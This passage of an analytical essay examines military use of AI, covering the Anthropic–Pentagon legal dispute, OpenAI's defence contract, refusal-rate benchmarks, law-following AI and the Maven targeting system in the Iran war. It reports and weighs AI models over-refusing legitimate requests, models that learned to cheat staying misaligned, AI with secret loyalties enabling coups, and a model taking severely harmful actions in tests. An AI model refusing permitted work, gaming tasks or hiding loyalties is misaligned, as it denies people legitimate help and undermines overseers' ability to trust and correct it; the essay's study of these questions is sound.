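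The usual reply is that control decides whether an army can use its other capabilities. CNAS argues that until recently AI was not good enough for most demanding security work, but that as it improves, trust will become the main limit on its use. For example, a planning system that would save a headquarters 100 hours of work a day if the staff used it for everything saves only 10 if they trust it with 10% of their tasks. Making the system 20% more productive raises the saving to 12 hours, while extending trust to 30% of the tasks raises it to 30.

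The gain from greater trust depends on how much the staff already trust the system. If they already used it for 90% of their work, complete trust would add only 10 hours. Other shortages can also make a capability unusable. A drone without a battery is as useless as one its commander doesn't trust, so alignment isn't special just because it is a bottleneck.

CNAS also argues that making a targeting system more capable can make it worse if it has learned the wrong objective, because it finds more of the wrong targets. A longer-lasting battery would only help it reach them. Alignment can therefore determine whether other improvements help or harm the army that pays for them, which separates it more clearly from batteries and databases.

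This reply is strongest for agents that plan operations or break into networks. In the cyber incidents, capable models pursued a task in ways their users never intended. The reply is weaker for a drone with a narrow job and a reliable boundary monitor, which might well benefit more from a better battery than from anything alignment researchers could offer.

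## The objection that obedience is not alignment

A commander generally wants a system that obeys, but many developers train their models to decline some requests. Critics of the argument's second premise therefore conclude that only part of alignment is a weapons asset. Instruction-following and corrigibility help a commander, but value alignment can lead a system to refuse orders.

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over limits on the military use of AI. The case is the best evidence so far of how a state at war treats a supplier that sets such limits. It is imperfect evidence for the objection because the limits were mainly contract terms rather than part of the model's behavior.

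### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute's first months. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

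That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, in a memo that also put speed first, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" terms.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, as the court later observed, because the first implies that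 the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, sent Anthropic new contract wording and told Amodei that they were "very close".

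Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In May the Pentagon approved other vendors. The two courts then reached opposite results.

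| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law that Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | To get a contract term it considered essential |
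| Whether Claude was a security risk | No: Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it | Yes: restrictions built into Claude had blocked government tasks |

The district court's ruling covered the first designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, and Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The second designation stands. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

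Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November, and the court appears not to have decided on a rehearing by early December.

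### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic authority. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A company that forbids a lawful military use is in effect making defence policy, and if several companies do it, commanders have to learn different rules for each model. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, agreed that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, worries about companies deciding wartime questions that states have a duty to decide.

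The Pentagon also had operational worries. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that officials could phone the company to ask for an exception to one of the limits. There might be no time to call during a missile attack. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation already under way, and he warned that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Since nobody can fully inspect a large model, an armed force that distrusts the developer has some reason to fear hidden faults.

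Anthropic's case starts from what Claude can do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that he based this judgement on knowledge of how the models fail. A supplier can set such a limit without claiming authority over the military, as an engine maker does when it specifies a maximum temperature. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people, and AI could turn them into a file on each person. A promise to stay within the law would protect those people less than it did when analysts had to read the records themselves.

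Anthropic also denied wanting a veto. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, offered to help it move to another supplier, and confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply decline to buy Claude. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

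The record supports Anthropic on the facts about sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But the Pentagon's argument about authority doesn't depend on sabotage. Anthropic's engine comparison also fits only its reliability limit, which should lapse once the models are good enough, and not its surveillance limit, because better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

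Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in Claude Gov. A monitor scored the risk of each prompt, but it could not block anything or send its scores to the company. An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 is closer to what the objection describes. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court treated the fact that built-in restrictions had blocked government tasks as a point in the Pentagon's favour. One US court has therefore accepted that training a model to decline requests can contribute to a national security risk.

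### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order. Its main reasons, given in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), were that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting AI, and that a deal might calm relations between the government and the AI labs. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk.

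OpenAI had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores, but it meant to uphold them differently. It accepted "all lawful purposes" in the contract but kept its models on its own cloud service, behind safety filters that it runs and updates, with cleared staff involved. OpenAI argued that this protects the limits better than usage terms alone because it can check for itself whether the Pentagon is keeping to them.

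The contract forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". This may not rule out much, since the weapons directive allows officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI answers that such weapons would need a model on board, which the agreement doesn't provide. It also argues that the contract ties the Pentagon to current law and policy even if either changes. But in the wording OpenAI published, only the testing requirement cites the January 2023 directive, while the human-control clause refers to "Department policy" without a date.

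With this concession, the Pentagon gave up something it probably didn't want. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak (2026) doubted that anyone would ever run a killer drone from the cloud, because the main attraction of an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when an enemy jams its link. OpenAI's surveillance terms cover more. An addition made on 2 March rules out deliberately monitoring Americans, including with data bought from companies, and the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service without a new agreement.

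Critics doubted that OpenAI could enforce any of this. One reader of Barak's essay pointed out that surveillance can look like ordinary data analysis when a model sees one request at a time. Another quoted a procurement expert who said contractors usually cannot end a contract even if the government breaches it, although OpenAI says it could. As The Intercept (2026) noted in March, OpenAI had not released the contract, so outsiders could not check its terms.

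The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract text, obtained through a lawsuit and made public in September, that called for special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation, and the Pentagon denies that any active contract contains the phrase. Whichever version the two sides signed, somebody at the Pentagon listed a low refusal rate as a requirement, which is good evidence that the military sees refusal as a fault in the product.

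### The memorandum's rule for vendors

In June, the White House made the lesson of the dispute general policy through a clause in NSPM-11 against companies' ability to disable or alter the forces' AI. The clause, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), also covers any ability to "prevent use of" a system. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

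In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, separates the question of who controls a system after delivery from the question of what the government may lawfully do with it in the Anthropic dispute. The vendor clause gives control to the government. Nguyen thinks nobody has established whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits on lawful use, and he would give the job to Congress. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the US would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

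Read literally, the clause applies to OpenAI's arrangement at least as well as to Anthropic's. OpenAI runs the filters and can update them, so it can prevent a use while the system is in service, whereas Anthropic handed over a model it could no longer change. Nguyen reads the clause as permitting what the government knows about and approves, and the government presumably approved OpenAI's filters when it signed.

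Trained refusals are a harder case, because the developer cannot switch them on or off after delivery, yet they may still stop the government from doing something it wants. If officials count them as preventing use, a supplier will have a strong commercial reason to train them out before delivery. The termination rule adds to that pressure, because a company cannot be sure how many refusals count as a pattern.

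### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Refusals are common on questions chosen to provoke them. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 31 general-purpose models and three military ones on 221 realistic questions that a model might wrongly consider unsafe. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions. If a response contained a phrase such as "I can't", a second model judged whether it was a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or an admission of ignorance. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

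| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 25.8 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 6.5 | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 12.8 | 45.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 1.2 | 60.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 0.0 | 98.2 | 0.0 |

With 221 questions, the sampling error on a rate near 45% is about seven percentage points either way. The gap between Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus is within that margin, but the gap between either of them and GPT 5.2 is too large to be explained by it. Among the general-purpose models, a Chinese one gave American soldiers the most answers. One of the military models, built on an OpenAI model, refused 96.7% of the questions, so a military label doesn't guarantee a compliant system. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the time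 when it responded immediately and 83% when it reasoned first, so reasoning evidently doesn't always make a model more willing to help.

It is hard to infer much about everyday use from these figures because the veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse. If such questions made up 5% of a staff officer's requests and a model refused 45% of them, it would refuse about 2% of all the officer's requests. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. None of the models in the table is still current, and the Claude models were commercial versions, not Claude Gov.

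The more serious gap for the objection is that the veterans meant every question to be legitimate, so a model that would help with anything, including a massacre, could get a perfect score. The test measures how often models refuse good requests, but not whether they can tell good requests from bad ones. A model that refuses to explain a terrorist group's tactics to the soldiers defending against it has confused the subject of the question with its purpose. A well-designed value-aligned system would answer. Some of the refusals that militaries complain about are therefore alignment failures, which better research could reduce without making the model obey unlawful orders.

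Deflections may do more harm than refusals. An officer who gets a refusal knows to ask someone else, but one who gets a vague answer about clearing a minefield could mistake it for a complete one.

### Why some lawyers want AI that can decline

The main legal case for refusal is *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should be loyal to their principals only within the law. The agents would refuse to break a broad set of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would also place duties on the agents directly, somewhat as it already does on corporations. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws as people do. Nobody can write a formula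 for a lawful target, and this approach avoids the need for one, but it relies on a model's judgement, which can't be proved correct.

Law-following is narrower than value alignment. A law-following agent would carry out a legal order even if it considered the order cruel or foolish. Law-following also differs from Anthropic's two limits, which rule out some uses that the law may permit. In principle, the Pentagon could buy a law-following system and still get "any lawful use" of it.

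The political case concerns coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, extends the warning about dictators to coup plotters, who also need others to cooperate. In August 1991 members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers: leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for its own use. They want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI in a coup, train AI systems to follow those rules, and inspect the systems for secret loyalties.

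If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Real conspirators choose their accomplices carefully and people follow each other's lead, so the true odds would be better for the plotters. But if 1,000 copies of one model replace those people, the copies will tend to make the same decision. If they all do, and the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead 99 times in 100. For the same reason, a dependable refusal would be very effective, since a plotter who cannot persuade one copy probably cannot persuade any. But a mistaken refusal could disable a whole force at once in the middle of a battle, which is a good reason for the military to buy models from several developers.

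A model's willingness to refuse gives little protection if it cannot recognise a plot. Barak imagines a tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies. Each agent sees an ordinary file and cannot tell why somebody chose that taxpayer. A human auditor who reads the news and talks to colleagues might notice that everyone on the list belongs to the opposition. Splitting a crime into innocent-looking tasks would work against soldiers too, but it works better against an agent that begins each task with no memory of the last.

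### The soldier's duty to disobey

Armed forces do not want unlimited obedience from people. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, an order to perform a military duty is presumed lawful, and service members disobey it at their own risk. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Obeying an unlawful order is no defence if the person knew it was unlawful, or if someone of ordinary sense would have known. After US soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had followed orders. A court-martial convicted him, and the military's highest court upheld the conviction.

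The Pentagon could therefore accept AI that declines manifestly unlawful orders without giving up any principle it applies to its own troops. The threshold for refusal is high, since a soldier has to obey a lawful order that seems unwise and may not ignore one merely because a lawyer could find grounds to question it. An AI with the same threshold would refuse far less often than the models in FitzGerald's test. It would also be less restrictive than Anthropic's contract, because a soldier cannot agree to serve on condition of never working with autonomous weapons. Anthropic set that condition much as a contractor might turn down part of a job.

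The comparison with soldiers has limits. A court-martial can punish a soldier for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one, so the soldier has reason to be careful about both obeying and refusing. An AI has no career or freedom to lose, and its threshold for refusing an order depends on what its developer rewarded in training. A soldier at My Lai could see unarmed families, while a planning agent might see only coordinates and a caption. An enemy could also plant false evidence to make the agent refuse.

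Defenders of the Pentagon's position would add that someone has to decide what is lawful. The executive branch has its own lawyers, who sometimes approve actions that courts later reject. A model that follows those lawyers may give no protection against a government that breaks the law. But if the model relies on its own reading of the law, the developer, through training, decides cases that belong to judges. The "manifestly unlawful" standard partly avoids this problem because it applies only where there is little room for disagreement. A model applying it would refuse an order to shoot prisoners but would probably allow many kinds of surveillance that Anthropic objected to.

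A corrigible system could openly refuse an order, report it to a legal officer or a higher headquarters, and accept being shut down or replaced. The commander could still give the job to someone else, who would then have to take responsibility for it. But this may not be enough for a ship under attack, where even a minute's delay from a mistaken refusal could get the crew killed.

### Three orders given to three systems

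Suppose an AI agent controls an armed drone and receives three orders. The first is to destroy a rocket launcher on an empty road. The second is to destroy a building that an old file lists as a command post, although the drone's camera shows children in a playground. The third is to bomb a market to punish the town. An obedient system carries out every order without comment. A cautious one declines whenever serious harm is likely. A value-aligned system considers the purpose of the order, the law and what it can see.

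| Order | Obedient system | Cautious system | Value-aligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful and sound: the launcher | Attacks | Often declines, and the launcher may fire | Attacks |
| Lawful but mistaken: the "command post" | Attacks a school | Declines | Reports the children and waits for an answer |
| Unlawful: the market | Attacks the market | Declines | Declines and reports the order |

Different principals would want different outcomes.

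| Order | Officer who gives it | Government that respects the law | Developer with Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher | Attack | Attack | Attack only if a person chose the target |
| The "command post" | Warning before any attack | Warning before any attack | Warning before any attack |
| The market | Attack | Refusal and a report | Refusal |

In the case of the mistaken order, everybody wants the AI to speak up. The officer meant to hit a command post, so even a system with no values of its own should give the warning if it follows instructions well. The warning also changes the legal position. An officer who honestly relied on the old file may have acted lawfully in giving the order, but could hardly repeat it lawfully after learning about the children. This case resembles the strike on the girls' school in Iran. It may be the most common of the three cases in which an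 AI's judgement helps, because armies probably make mistakes more often than they order massacres.

The main disagreement is over who would want a value-aligned weapon. An officer who gives an unlawful order wants the weapon to obey, but a law-abiding government wants it to refuse, since the officer is misusing state property. For that government, value alignment protects the chain of command much as a permissive action link does by preventing unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. If the unlawful order comes from the head of government, nobody higher up wants a refusal, and the coup argument applies. Value alignment is therefore an obstacle to any user with unlawful aims, but it is an obstacle to the state only when the people running the state have such aims.

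The grid assumes that the value-aligned system judges correctly, which no real system always does. Let *b* be the share of orders that are bad, *d* the share of bad orders the system stops, and *f* the share of good orders it stops by mistake. If a bad attack costs *C* and a missed good one costs *S*, the system is better than an obedient one when

*b* × *d* × *C* > (1 − *b*) × *f* × *S*.

The practical appeal of AI that can decline orders depends heavily on how rarely it declines good ones. Suppose 1% of orders are bad and a value-aligned system stops 90% of them. If it also stops 1% of good orders, it is worth having only when carrying out a bad attack does at least 1.1 times as much harm as missing a good one. If it stops 5% of good orders, the ratio rises to 5.5, which many governments would accept, considering what a bombed school does to a war effort. If it stops 45%, the ratio is about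 50, and a commander would have a strong case for the obedient system.

### Whether a military can keep the obedience and drop the rest

A defender of the original argument can accept all of this and still call alignment research a weapons asset. Whoever trains a model can use alignment methods, so a state that trains its own can use them to instill the values it chooses. The objection would then apply to particular models, such as a Claude with refusals the Pentagon dislikes, but not to the research behind them. One reader of Barak's essay made a similar point with regret, writing that a technique for giving AI admirable values is little help if armed governments demand AI that does whatever it is told.

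Another reader went further and argued that researchers who align AI with its owners should quit, because the owners are the danger. That follows only if obedience is the part of alignment that gets used. The Pentagon's request for minimal refusals and the memorandum's termination rule suggest that US officials, at least, are pushing for obedience.

The reply assumes that a model's obedience doesn't depend on its having good values, which may be wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, models that had learned to cheat on their tasks stayed misaligned in other situations even after safety training. A model that learns to help with atrocities might likewise become less honest with its own commander. If so, a state that wanted dependable weapons would have a selfish reason to keep some of the model's good values. But the experiment concerned cheating on tests, and no public study appears to have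 tried this with a military model.

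## The objection that militaries put speed before control

The argument's first premise is that armed forces need control over AI before they can use it widely. If so, they should be willing to wait for that control. But in the January 2026 memo that set out his demand for "any lawful use" terms, defence secretary Pete Hegseth mostly told them not to wait. Critics conclude that control matters less to the Pentagon in practice than its principles suggest.

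### The January 2026 strategy

The memo is a strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force. In it, the Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Several provisions put this into practice:

- The newest AI models must reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and this pace is a primary criterion for buying models.
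- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Testing and certification appear on a list of areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers".
- Leaders of the main AI projects must report every month on how fast they deploy.
- Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The strategy also requires measuring how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions, but the public text doesn't require measuring errors or accidents.

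In the line about "imperfect alignment", Hegseth may have meant that projects should start before every office has signed off, not that the military should accept AI with the wrong goals. Officials often use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices, and according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he used almost the same words in a January speech, just after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The other provisions favour speed on either reading.

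The waiver board could matter more than the slogan. It may be able to waive the testing rules in the Pentagon's weapons directive, because the directive is a policy and not a statute. It cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires by law for major weapons. No waiver of a weapons test appears to have become public.

The case for speed is that military AI is a race in which the side that fields a system first discovers its faults first. The strategy calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, had asked how the US would respond if a rival handed decisions to machines that proved faster, even if their decisions were bad.

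Whether faster but worse decisions win depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one side's system attacks a target every minute and is right 90% of the time, while the other's takes three minutes and is right 99% of the time. In an hour, the fast side makes 54 correct attacks and 6 mistaken ones, while the careful side averages about 20 correct attacks and 0.2 mistaken ones. The fast side does better unless a mistake does more than about six times as much harm as a correct attack does good. If a ship is shooting down missiles over open water, a mistake may only waste ammunition. Near a town, a mistake can do far more than six times as much harm as destroying a rocket launcher does good, so Work's worry gives little reason to hurry there.

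The strategy also describes the US as already ahead of its adversaries. A country with a lead has some time for testing, though it may not know how much. Quick updates can also improve control, since newer Claude models were less prone than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in Anthropic's tests. But a new model can bring new faults, and tests of the old model give only partial evidence about the new one.

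### What a month of testing can show

By the 3/*p* rule used earlier, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000. Over 30 days, that is 1,000 trials a day. The 30 days also have to cover installation and security checks. If those took 20 days, testers would need to run 3,000 trials a day in the remaining ten. A single failure would raise the total from 30,000 to about 47,000 trials.

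The last column of the table shows how many failures to expect in 13,000 uses, which is about the number of targets US forces struck in the first 38 days of the war in Iran.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Trials per day for 30 days | Expected failures in 13,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

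Flying a physical drone a thousand times a day, each time against an opponent who adapts, is hardly realistic. A language model could work through 30,000 planning problems in a day or so, but somebody has to judge the plans. If an officer takes ten minutes over each, that takes 5,000 hours, or about 21 officers working eight hours a day for the whole month. A department with three million civilian and military staff can spare that many. Serious testing of a planning model is therefore possible within the deadline, provided that the Pentagon assigns the people in advance.

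Most uses of a new model don't need such a low failure rate. A model that drafts routine letters can fail one time in 100 without much harm. The risk is that a model passes tests suited to office work and then goes into an agent that helps to choose targets. The strategy calls for agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it), and the 30-day goal applies equally to all these uses.

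### What the auditors found

The most detailed outside check on the Pentagon's conduct is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published on 14 October 2026. Its subject is "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued six tenets to put the 2020 principles, including "governable", into effect. They cover:

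- oversight of AI across the department
- the trust of the people who use it, through training, testing and real-time monitoring
- responsible practice throughout design and purchase
- formal requirements for each system
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies
- a skilled workforce

A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 lines of work. According to GAO, the plan was meant to speed up adoption by building trust and overcoming hesitancy. The Pentagon's official view at that time was that control would help it adopt AI faster.

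The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", though she said the department had signalled that people should follow them.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and tools for processing surveillance. Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

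The figure of six is hard to interpret, because a good safety team finds risks. The four offices that had found none may have had safer projects or may not have looked hard. The answers about requirements and monitoring are more worrying, although Czyz noted that some projects were at an early stage.

The staffing figures don't depend on the survey. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but only three were filled as of February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during the ongoing reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

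Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon counted 378 AI uses in February, and officials believed the true number was higher. The ten were not a random sample, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Even if they had been, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

The survey also ran from June to August 2025, so it cannot show the effects of the January strategy. Some of the neglect started earlier. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and officials blamed competing work, including a government-wide effort on AI risk. The previous administration had written detailed principles but also let the council lapse, perhaps without ever deciding that control didn't matter.

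### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the strategy and one day after President Trump's order against Anthropic. The phase-out had barely begun, and US forces used Claude in the opening attack.

Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, targeting software from the American company Palantir that grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven now combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, and that Claude was added in late 2024. An officer can ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance, and the software suggests which unit should attack each one and with which weapon. The Decoder adds that the software accounts for weapon stocks and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for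 a strike. Officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. It is less clear how many of these the AI proposed. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a Washington Post report that Maven with Claude suggested "hundreds of targets". A later article in The Decoder puts the number at roughly 1,000 for the first day.

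A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to check a target against recent images and public records, checking all thousand would take 500 hours, which is one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The US had prepared many of the targets years in advance, and military lawyers had reviewed them, so planners may have thought fresh checks unnecessary.

On the first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and other counts reach at least 168. The building was once inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016, but US records still listed the site as military.

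Accounts of the AI's part in this differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that people who compiled the target lists had missed the change, and that an internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes, found that Maven recommended the mislabelled site and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. All three accounts could be true. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had not released its own inquiry by 26 November.

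On these accounts, the software worked roughly as its designers intended but used bad data. Better instruction-following would not have saved the school, but a system that searched for contrary evidence and warned the officer might have, as in the "command post" case in the previous section.

The Pentagon's staffing decisions are more direct evidence of how much it wanted control. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that in February Hegseth cut the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike, and linked this partly to the cuts. The Pentagon therefore cut the number of people who check targets at about the time it began striking them much faster. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing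 civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them".

Nobody outside the government knows the campaign's error rate. If only one of the 13,000 targets was a mistake, the rate would be below 1 in 10,000, which is lower than most test programmes could demonstrate. But journalists reported damage to other civilian sites, and mistakes that nobody investigates aren't counted. Lewis considers the lack of checking afterwards a bigger danger than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

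Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. The system has probably improved since then. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of the technology in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which increased in that period. The increase may have had other causes, since the US also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

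The campaign is a serious problem for premise 1 as it stands. A military used AI widely in a major war without settling how to control it. It could do so because people still approved the attacks, however briefly, and commanders accepted their approval as control. Premise 1 is more plausible for weapons and agents that act without a person approving each step.

The campaign gives only mixed support to the case for speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded it, said in March that AI let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". By July he had told Washington that US forces had hit most of the targets on the list, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. AI may well have saved American lives by helping US forces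 destroy missile launchers sooner, but after the first months the US had greater needs than choosing targets faster.

### Whether distrust brings control back

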